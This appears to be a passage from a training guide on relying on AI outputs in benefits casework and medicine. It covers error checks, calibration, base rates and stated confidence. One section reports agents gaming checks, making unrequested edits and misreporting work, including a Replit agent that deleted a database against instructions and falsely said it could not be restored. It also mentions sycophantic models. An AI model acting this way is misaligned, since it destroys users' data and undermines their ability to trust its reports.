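The version matters too. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first. A doctor who reads the encouraging 2026 results has to find out which version her hospital runs and whether the hospital tuned it. All four health systems in the study had tuned the model, so their results don't show how an untuned one performs.

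Her hospital is in a good position to ask because, as Dutta and colleagues note, Epic gives its customers the full details of how it developed the model. Outsiders have a harder time getting information, and the 2026 researchers got Epic's own test results from a Microsoft Teams meeting.

### Language models need a list for each task

The sepsis model and the fraud score each do one job, but a caseworker might use the same language model to summarise a file, draft a letter and work out whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The provider can't test the model on every job customers might give it. The system card may contain scores on public tests, but the agency won't learn from it how often the model overlooks a change of income in a claimant's file.

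Users are also bad at guessing which tasks a model can do. The classic demonstration is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It used the GPT-4 of April 2023, so its results are out of date, even though a journal only published them in 2026. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because tasks on either side can look equally hard to a person.

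About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks around launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 handled well. Those with access to it finished more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got better marks. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer. Of those working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and only 60% of those who had GPT-4 and also received videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

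That last figure should worry anyone planning a course, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The material taught the consultants how to get good results from the tool. It helped slightly on the shoe tasks, but those tasks would not have shown them where the tool failed. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

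The brand task was the only one in the experiment that the researchers deliberately designed so that GPT-4 would fail without careful human guidance. The result shows that capable professionals can be misled in this way, but not how often it happens at work. Current models might well solve the brand case. If so, a consultant who still avoids AI for such cases because of a 2023 training course is now relying on it too little.

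The agency therefore has to draw up its own list of limits. For example, it could take 30 old files in which it knows every change of income, ask the model to list the changes, and count the files with mistakes. It should include awkward files, such as those with two employers or handwritten payslips, and report their results separately, as the pathologists wanted for crushed tissue. A good result on summaries is little evidence that the model calculates well, so each task needs its own test.

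A small test can make a model look more reliable than it is. If the model makes no mistakes in 30 files, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, because a model that fails on one file in ten would make no mistakes in 30 files about 4% of the time. If it made no mistakes in 300 files, the agency could be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, at least for files like those it tested.

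The list should give the model's version and the date of the test, because an update can remove some errors and introduce others. After each update, the agency should repeat the tests on the same files, to compare the results, and add some new files. Caseworkers need to know which tasks are on the list and to check the output in full if they use the model for anything else, but they don't need to run the tests.

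### A training objective

An earlier objective asked the caseworker to pick out claims that fall outside the score's intended purpose. Before she can do that at work, she has to be able to find the limits in the documents and notice when they are missing:

Before seeing any scores, the caseworker receives the provider's instructions for use, the agency's latest validation report and the release notes for the current version. The trainer has removed the answers to some of the six questions from these documents without saying how many. Within 40 minutes, with the documents open, she correctly answers every question that they still cover, points to the passage that supports each answer, and names the person to ask about each gap. She then sorts ten proposed uses of the score by whether the documents support them, accepting at most one unsupported use and rejecting at most one supported use.

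The figures are again invented. The agency should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the system in a way that alters the answers. For a language model, the agency's own list of tested tasks would replace the validation report. A caseworker who fills a gap with a plausible guess should fail, even if the guess is right, because at work nobody will tell her when it's wrong.

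## Recognising signs of unreliable output

A claim can be wrongly flagged even when it falls well within the score's intended purpose. The caseworker can learn from the agency's validation report how often this happens, but not which claims are affected. To identify those, she has to examine the individual claim, and what she should look for depends on the type of system.

### How scores, generated text and agents fail

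A score can be wrong because its inputs are wrong or missing, because the case is unlike those the provider used to train the model, or because circumstances have changed since the training. None of these problems changes how the score looks on the screen. Suppose an employer reports a month's wages twice, so a claimant who earned and declared 1,200 has 2,400 in the wage record. The score flags the claim just as it would if the claimant had hidden half their income, but anyone who checks the payslip can see the mistake.

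Missing inputs are easy to overlook. For example, a clinician who sees a low score from Epic's sepsis model soon after a patient arrives should check for a blood count before giving the score any weight.

Outdated training data may show up only in the total number of flagged claims. If the minimum wage rises after the provider has trained the fraud score, ordinary wages start to look suspiciously high and the score flags more honest people. If flags rise from 135 in one batch of 1,000 claims to 200 in the next, either fraud has increased or the score no longer suits the claimants. A caseworker who notices the jump should report it, even though she can't tell which explanation is right.

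A language model can invent a fact or a source, leave out something important, or go along with a mistake in the user's question. The best records of invented sources come from courts. In August 2025 a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer over a brief appealing a denied Social Security claim. Cronkite News (2025) reported that the judge found 12 of the brief's 19 cited cases to be fabricated, misleading or unsupported. Some of the invented cases had case numbers and the initials of real judges. Such details make a citation look trustworthy, but a model can invent them too.

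To check a legal citation produced by AI, someone has to open the case and read the cited passage, not just confirm that the case exists. LawDistrict, a company that analysed 3,609 AI errors in court filings, classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). On those figures, a lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would miss nearly half the errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* also describes citations that lead to a different case from the one named, and page numbers that don't support the claim.

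It is hard to say how often current tools make such errors. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve documents before answering, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their research dates from 2024, so the rates for today's tools may differ. Counts of court cases don't help much either, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text and the counts leave out errors that no judge noticed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors, and *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) mentions a public database with more than 2,000 decisions. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters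 of 2026, which could be due to better tools or more careful lawyers.

A reader cannot detect an omission from the output alone. If a model summarises a claimant's file and leaves out a second job, every sentence in the summary can still be true. The caseworker can only catch the omission by starting from the file, for instance by listing the employers and household members before she reads the summary.

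Language models also tend to agree with their users. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this reinforces what people already believe and discourages them from checking. A caseworker who asks a model why a claimant hid her income may well get a fluent account of something that never happened. The caseworker would do better to ask for the income shown on each payslip and on the declaration, and compare the figures herself.

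An agent can report work that it never did. For example, an agent that matched a month of invoices to payments might have skipped some of them. If its task was to get the list of discrepancies down to zero, it might raise the permitted difference until every invoice passes. It might also do something nobody asked for, such as editing an invoice to match the payment. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. A user in his position learns more from checking the log and the database than from reading the agent's account of them.

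As with language models, a general error rate would mean little, so the agency has to test its agent on its own invoices.

### Which signs people go by

People who know about these failures can still miss them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers had a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

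| Theta's answer came with | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI system Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% of participants would have asked a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, compared with 28.2% if it gave one. Sources without an explanation helped both when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

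This doesn't mean that providers should remove explanations. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved in the same way, they would have got about 74% of the answers right with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources only. But the user's job is to catch the wrong answers, and the explanations made that harder.

Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked on none of the source links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Even those who clicked were wrong nearly two thirds of the time, although the links were real and mostly accurate. People who open a source also need to find the passage that settles the question.

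Contradictions within an answer helped participants somewhat in spotting errors. In one answer, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Anyone could have caught the error about Brazil using the numbers in the answer, but strikingly many participants didn't.

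Experts did much better in a quiz tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in teams, each with two AI teammates. A team first gave its own answer, then saw the AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making a final choice. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. They knew the subject and had committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, whereas Kim's participants mostly had nothing to compare Theta's answer with.

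The tournament also shows which explanations the players trusted. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations the team chose. The best predictor of a right answer was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which was accurate 76% of the time. Citing specific clues from the question was accurate 74% of the time, and coherent reasoning 72%. Other features predicted the players' choices, including quotation marks (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and words in common with it (63%), but these were only weak signs that the answer was right.

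This result is not a good enough reason to tell caseworkers to look for understanding and coherence. About 59% of the AI answers were right, so someone who accepted every answer would already do that well, and 76% is a smaller gain than it sounds. The explanations were also rated for understanding and coherence by GPT-4o, a language model, which may have given higher ratings partly because it knew the answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer can't rate explanations that way.

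The use of specific clues is more promising, because it was the only feature that ranked high for both right answers and the players' choices. A user can also check a specific clue, whereas quotation marks alone only suggest that there is something to look for. If a summary refers to "the payslip of 3 March", for example, the caseworker can look for that payslip.

Picture-based explanations haven't solved the problem either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations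 recovered 2.3 of the lost points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so they may not have helped.

These explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from one, a clinician has to recognise that the marked area is irrelevant to the diagnosis and therefore distrust the model. A later experiment on brain scans had a similar result with a model that was not deliberately biased. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and reached 88.5% when they also had heatmap-style explanations, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

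### Useful and misleading cues

The table sorts the cues by whether they help a user to find errors. Stated confidence is missing because it needs separate treatment.

| Cue | Use | How strongly it predicts an error | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document in the file contradicts the output | Useful | Very strongly, provided the document is right | A few minutes; in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened sources took about a minute longer per question |
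| A cited source does not exist or does not support the claim | Useful | The claim has lost its support, though it may still be true | A search, then reading the passage |
| The output contradicts itself | Useful | Strongly, but many errors lack it: Kim and colleagues found it in 3 of 12 wrong explanations and none of 12 right ones | Careful reading |
| The answer changes when the user asks again | Useful for generated text | At least one answer is wrong if only one can be right | Another run or two |
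| Two models disagree | Useful | At least one is wrong, but not necessarily the first | Access to a second model |
| The explanation mentions no specific facts of the case | Fairly useful | Moderately: citing specific clues gave the correct verdict on 74% of answers in Gor and colleagues' tournament | A minute or so |
| Fluency and confident tone | Misleading | No measured value; models state inventions as fluently as facts | None |
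| Length | Misleading | Longer explanations were not reliably better in the tournament | None |
| A plausible explanation | Misleading | Wrong answers have them too; acceptance of wrong answers rose from 78.2% to 82.8% in Kim and colleagues' experiment | None |
| Quotation marks and familiar wording | Misleading | Weakly, although players often chose by them | None, until someone checks the quotation |
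| The output agrees with the user's first answer | Misleading if taken as proof | Depends on how often user and system make the same mistakes | None |

Users pick up the misleading cues just by reading. A caseworker can't help noticing that a summary is well written, so she needs a habit of checking something else before she trusts it.

Most of the useful cues can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. If a model gives two different incomes for the same claimant, something is wrong, but it may also repeat a mistake and give the same wrong income twice. The caseworker should repeat her question in a new conversation, using the same neutral words. If she instead replies that the first answer looks wrong, the model may change it simply to match her view. Rerunning a fraud score is normally pointless because the same inputs produce the same score.

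Agreement with the user misled teams in the tournament more than any other cue. In 31 cases, a team started with a wrong answer, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these cases (65%). In the other 967 cases in which a team was wrong and an AI could have helped, they failed only 2.0% of the time. The sample of 31 is small, but the difference is very large. A caseworker who already suspects a claimant should therefore be particularly careful when the score flags the claim.

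### Checking in order of cost

A caseworker with a pile of claims can't do every possible check on each one. It makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. **Inputs.** She compares the wages, dates and household details that the score used with the documents in the file. With generated text, she makes sure that the model received the whole file. With an agent, she makes sure that it worked on the right month.
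2. **Scope.** She checks that the claim falls within the score's intended purpose, or that the agency has tested the language model on this task.
3. **Sources.** She finds the passage behind every fact that the decision depends on. For an agent's work, she looks at the log and at the records it changed.
4. **Independent recomputation.** She works out the answer herself, for example by adding up the payslips, and preferably does so before she looks at the system's figure.
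5. **Second opinion.** She asks a colleague to read the file without telling him about the flag or her own view.

She can stop once a check shows that the output is unusable. With the doubled wages, she can stop after checking the inputs. The claim may still be fraudulent for some other reason, but the flag is no longer evidence of fraud. If the output passes a check, she should decide how much further to go based on the harm a wrong decision would do. Before she stops someone's payment, she should at least get as far as checking the sources.

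Rechecking only part of an agent's work can falsely reassure the user. Suppose the agent mishandled 5% of the invoices and the user rechecks ten at random. About 60% of the time, the sample will contain no mishandled invoices. If the user rechecks 60, the chance of this falls to about 5%. If even one mistake would be serious, the user needs a check that covers every invoice, such as comparing the totals with the bank statement.

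The time these checks take also explains why users concentrate on flagged claims. If the first three checks take five minutes per claim, the 135 flagged claims take a little over 11 hours. The 865 unflagged claims would take 72 hours, and only ten of them are fraudulent. An agency can reasonably decide to check only a sample of the unflagged claims, but then it shouldn't blame its caseworkers for the frauds outside the sample.

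### Why two models can make the same mistake

Asking a second model instead of a colleague to check output can leave serious errors in place. In a trademark case, a New York lawyer said he put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026. The judge did not object to his using AI for research, but held that citing cases without reading them would have broken the rules by itself.

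A second model is a poor check if it tends to fail where the first one does. Two language models trained on much the same web pages can repeat the same popular misconception. Two fraud scores trained on the same past investigations will both reflect the investigators' habits. Even two very different systems will both be wrong if they use the doubled wage record. A model that is shown the first model's answer before giving its own may also repeat it.

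Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong in about one case and both right in about 81, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1% of the time. If they share five of their ten errors, they agree in 90 cases and are wrong in five of them, or almost 6%. If they share all ten, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time, so consulting the second model makes people more confident in the answer without making it more reliable.

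The 16 AI systems in the quiz tournament varied in design, but their errors still overlapped. Gor and colleagues' figures imply that both of a team's AIs were wrong on about 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been roughly 16%. Some of this overlap surely comes from questions that were hard for every system, and the two AIs didn't always give the same wrong answer. The players found agreement between their AIs very useful. When they gave up their own answer for one that both AIs shared, the shared answer was right every time in the researchers' analysis. However, that analysis left out the cases in which the team and both AIs were all wrong, which are the cases where agreement misleads.

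When the caseworker wants a second opinion, she should look for different evidence more than for a different model. A colleague who phones the employer can find out that it reported the wages twice, an error that no model can detect from the wage record.

### A training objective

To test all this, a trainer can use *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among real or simulated outputs to see whether a user catches them. For caseworkers who use both the fraud score and AI-written summaries, the objective could be:

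The caseworker receives 15 flagged claims and 15 AI-written summaries that she has not seen before, with the complete files and the time she would normally have. Nine of the 30 outputs contain planted errors, of which three are wrong inputs, three are invented facts and three are omissions. She does not know how many there are. She marks each output that she would not rely on and points to the document that shows the error. She finds at least eight of the nine errors and wrongly marks no more than two of the other 21 outputs.

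The figures are invented, like those in the earlier objectives. The trainer should make some of the correct summaries short and clumsy, and give some of the wrong ones polished explanations and quotations. Otherwise a caseworker could pass by judging the style. She also has to point to a document, since someone who marks a summary because it "sounds off" may be right in the test without learning anything that helps her with the next file. For staff who approve an agent's work, the trainer would replace the summaries with agents' reports and logs, and seed them with unfinished work, shortcuts and unrequested changes.

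## Interpreting uncertainty

A flagged claim can pass every check in the file and still be honest. The caseworker then has to judge how likely fraud is. The system may display information about that likelihood in any of the forms below, some of which look more informative than they are.

| What the user sees | Example | What it means | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk score | 0.8 | The system ranks this claim above claims with lower scores | An 80% chance of fraud, unless someone has checked this |
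| A probability | 40% chance of fraud | Of 100 claims marked 40%, about 40 should be fraudulent | That this holds for every group of claimants |
| A range | Monthly income of 900 to 1,500, at 90% | About nine in ten such ranges should contain the true income | That an income of 1,800 is impossible |
| A set of answers | "Undeclared job or employer error" | The right answer is in the set in a stated share of cases | That the answers in the set are equally likely |
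| Hedged words | "Probably has a second job" | Very little, until someone compares the wording with results | A particular probability |
| An abstention | "No recommendation" | The system's rule for withholding advice applied to this claim | That the claim is honest, or that advice on other claims is right |
| Nothing | "Has a second job" | The system displays no uncertainty | That there is none |

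A flag shows the caseworker that a claim's risk score was above a cut-off, but not what the score was. Someone at the provider or the agency chose the cut-off.

### From the base rate to an answer

Our fraud score flags 80% of fraudulent claims, but about 30% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. Its provider could truthfully advertise that it catches 80% of fraud, and a caseworker who hears this may well conclude that a flagged claim has an 80% chance of being fraudulent. To judge a flagged claim, she needs the 30% figure.

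The calculation starts from the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is among the cases the system processes. Here 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, so the base rate is 5%. The score flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 honest claims (10%). Of the 135 flagged claims, 40 are fraudulent, or 29.6%.

The same sum in percentages is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.135} \approx 0.296$$

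The flag is still useful, because a flagged claim has about a 30% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 5% for all claims. For an unflagged claim, the chance is about 1.2% (10 of 865). Whether 30% is enough to stop someone's payment depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and weighing those harms is part of the decision to override.

Now suppose the agency uses the same score for another benefit, where only 1% of claims are fraudulent. The score still flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones.

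| In 1,000 claims | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 10 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Honest claims flagged | 95 | 99 |
| All flagged claims | 135 | 107 |
| Chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent | 29.6% | 7.5% |

If a caseworker moved from the first benefit to the second, the only difference on her screen would be slightly fewer flags, but more than nine in ten of the people she investigated would be honest. The same thing happens if the agency introduces an earlier check that removes the obvious frauds before scoring. A low base rate also helps explain why so few of Epic's sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan were right.

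The agency has to estimate the base rate from a random sample of all its claims. The share of past investigations that found fraud will be much too high, because investigators pick claims that already look suspicious.

The 30% is also an average over all flagged claims, so it's only the caseworker's starting point. Finding that the same wages were recorded twice would make fraud much less likely, while finding a second employer the claimant never declared would make it much more likely.

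### Percentages or counts of people

Psychologists have given people problems like this one for decades, and most people get them wrong. In a 1995 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, participants answered correctly about 16% of the time when the problem used percentages and about 46% of the time when it used counts of people. In McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, the averages were far lower, roughly 4% for percentages and 24% for counts.

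Counts probably help because they already include the base rate. The numbers 40 and 95 reflect how few claimants commit fraud, whereas a reader given 80% and 10% has to remember to multiply each by the size of its group. For the same reason, all the counts have to come from the same 1,000 claims, and rewriting "80%" as "80 in 100" isn't enough.

An agency should therefore put counts in its validation report. But the meta-analysis's figures suggest that about three quarters of people fail to work out the answer even with counts, so it would be unwise to rely on caseworkers to do the calculation. The agency can do it for them and print the result next to the flag: "About 30 in 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent." The caseworker then needs to know what the figure refers to and when it stops applying.

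### Why a score of 0.8 need not mean 80%

Our fraud score is a number between 0 and 1, and the agency flags claims that score 0.5 or more. Scores like this are often reliable for ranking claims, so a claim at 0.8 is more suspicious than one at 0.6, but not as probabilities of fraud. One common reason is that fraud is rare, so a provider may train the model on data in which half the claims are fraudulent to give it enough examples to learn from. Unless the provider corrects for this, the scores will be far too high for an agency where only 5% of claims are fraudulent.

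*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the outputs given an 80% probability are right. To check calibration, the agency groups claims into score bands and compares the average score in each band with the share of claims that turned out to be fraudulent. The figures here are invented to match the 1,000 claims.

| Score | Claims | Average score | Frauds expected from the scores | Actual frauds | Actual share |
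|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 (no flag) | 865 | 0.10 | 86.5 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.69 | 75 | 0.60 | 45 | 12 | 16% |
| 0.7 to 0.89 | 40 | 0.80 | 32 | 16 | 40% |
| 0.9 and above | 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 12 | 60% |

Forty percent of claims that score around 0.8 are fraudulent, so anyone who reads 0.8 as the probability of fraud will think the risk is twice what it is.

Researchers often summarise such a table in one number, the expected calibration error:

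$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $n_b$ is the number in band $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average stated probability in that band and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that turned out positive. The formula averages the gaps between the stated and actual figures, weighting each band by its number of cases. For the fraud score, the four bands contribute 0.0765, 0.033, 0.016 and 0.007, which add up to about 0.13, so the scores are off by about 13 percentage points on average.

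This number can easily mislead people who use the score, and they are better off with the table. Most of the claims are unflagged, and for those the average score and the actual share of fraud differ by only about nine points. Among the 135 flagged claims, which are the ones a caseworker sees, the average score is 0.71 and the actual share of fraud is 0.30, a gap of more than 40 points. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that the error also has no direction, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. It also changes with the choice of bands.

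*Discrimination*, in the statistical sense, is how well a score or a person separates correct cases from incorrect ones, or in this example fraudulent claims from honest ones. The usual measure is the AUC, which the sepsis researchers also used. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the fraud score's four bands give about 0.87. The score therefore ranks claims well, although the probabilities it gives are inaccurate.

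Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. The agency could replace the numbers on the screen with the actual shares, so that a claim scored 0.8 shows "40%". The order of the claims would stay the same, so discrimination would not change. But the agency would need to check the new figures on fresh claims, and they would be wrong again if the base rate changed.

Calibration alone is of little use. A system that displayed "5% chance of fraud" for each of the 1,000 claims would be perfectly calibrated, because 50 of them are fraudulent, but it would not help the caseworker decide which ones to look at.

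### Right overall and wrong for a group

Suppose the agency makes that repair, and 40 claims now show a 40% chance of fraud. Sixteen of them are fraudulent, exactly as they should be. Then someone splits them by type of claimant:

| Claims marked 40% | Claims | Frauds | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wages | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Self-employed | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Together | 40 | 16 | 40% |

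The figure is right overall but wrong for every claimant in the table. A caseworker who trusts it will suspect self-employed people four times as much as she should and the others too little. She won't see this in the overall calibration table, because the two errors cancel out.

The agency can find this only by checking groups separately, and it soon runs short of cases. With two frauds in 20 claims, the true rate for self-employed people could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 32%. The agency can therefore reject the displayed 40%, but it doesn't have enough evidence to display 10% instead. It makes sense to start with the groups that the provider's instructions warn about, those whose data reach the system by a different route, and those that the law protects. Until the agency has figures for a group, the caseworker should treat the probability of fraud for its members as unknown,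 whatever the screen shows.

### Ranges and prediction sets

To interpret a range such as "monthly income between 900 and 1,500", the user has to know what share of cases it should cover and what it describes. Statisticians might estimate that hairdressers in the region earn 1,200 a month on average, give or take 20, while individual hairdressers earn anything from 600 to 2,000. A caseworker who mistook the first range for the second would suspect nearly every hairdresser of misreporting.

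A *prediction set* expresses uncertainty about categories, as a range does for numbers. It lists every answer the system can't rule out, so that the list contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction. For example, a model that suggests why a claimant's declared income differs from the wage record might have four possible explanations to consider: an undeclared job, an employer's error, a late declaration or a mix-up with another person.

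1. The agency takes 99 past claims that it did not use for training and whose true explanation it knows.
2. For each one, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the true explanation and subtracts this from 1. A large result means that the model did badly on that claim.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Say this is 0.85.
4. For a new claim, the system lists every explanation with a probability of at least 0.15, which is 1 minus 0.85.

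If the model gives a new claim a probability of 0.55 for an undeclared job, 0.30 for an employer's error, 0.10 for a late declaration and 0.05 for a mix-up, the caseworker sees the first two explanations.

The argument for the 90% is short. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its own result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The chance that it lands in the first 90 is 90%, and whenever it does, the true explanation is in the set. In general, with $n$ past cases and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the procedure uses the result at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and guarantees

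$$P(\text{true answer is in the set}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Remarkably, this holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model just produces longer lists.

The guarantee applies to claims on average, not to each individual claim. Imagine 1,000 new claims, of which 800 come from people with one employer and 200 from people with several. The system's sets contain the true explanation for 760 of the first group (95%) and 140 of the second (70%). That is 900 of 1,000, so the system meets its 90% guarantee. But when a claimant has several employers, the caseworker's set omits the true explanation 30% of the time. A set with only one explanation can also mislead, because it looks certain but may be wrong more than 10% of the time.

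The agency can run the procedure separately for people with one employer and people with several. The 90% guarantee then holds for each group, if the agency has enough past claims for both. But without extra assumptions about how claims behave, no such procedure can guarantee 90% for each individual claim and still produce sets short enough to be useful. The guarantee also stops holding when new claims no longer resemble the old ones, for instance after a change in the rules on declaring income.

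### How accurate is a language model's stated confidence?

Users can ask a language model how sure it is. The number it writes in reply is generated text, like the rest of the answer. It differs from the probabilities the model computes for each possible next word, and commercial tools often don't reveal those probabilities.

Models differ widely in how well their stated probabilities match the outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact words from books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It graded the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer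 counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it's right and 0.81 if it's wrong.

Someone who guessed at random among the four options and honestly stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, came last with 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration, but a model can hardly do worse than the random guesser without being badly overconfident.

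Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit by the company Toryx, includes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost identical average confidence, 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time, but Gemini was right only 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time but stated an average confidence of 89.3, so a user who ranked the models by stated confidence would have placed it below Gemini. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants.

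The audit's harder test asked models to find answers in a folder of financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%. Sánchez reports that confidence was the same whether an answer was right or wrong. If so, it did not help in choosing which answers to check. Some of the audit's other conclusions changed with the grading method, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

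Stated confidence can also be very wrong and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates for these averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). The expected calibration error was 0.51, about four times that of our invented fraud score.

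The model's estimates still helped to distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that selects the problems it rates itself most likely to solve will tend to select those it has misjudged. Open research problems are also very different from a benefits file, and predicting success before starting differs from judging a finished answer.

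Until the agency has measured how accurate a model's stated confidence is, it should use that confidence only to decide which outputs to check first. If a model summarises 50 files and gives a confidence percentage for each summary, a caseworker could start with the lowest percentages, but she should still check the summaries marked 95%. To find out how often that model's 95% summaries are correct on that task, the agency needs a few hundred summaries with known errors.

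### How people read an answer without a number

Users usually see no number for a model's confidence and have to infer it from the text. Steyvers and his colleagues measured how well people do this. They took the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, then showed participants only the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right.

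| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the models held information that would have helped, which the researchers call the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap: people's estimates were further from the models' true accuracy than the internal probabilities were, mostly because people overestimated the models. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, less than a participant might reasonably have expected.

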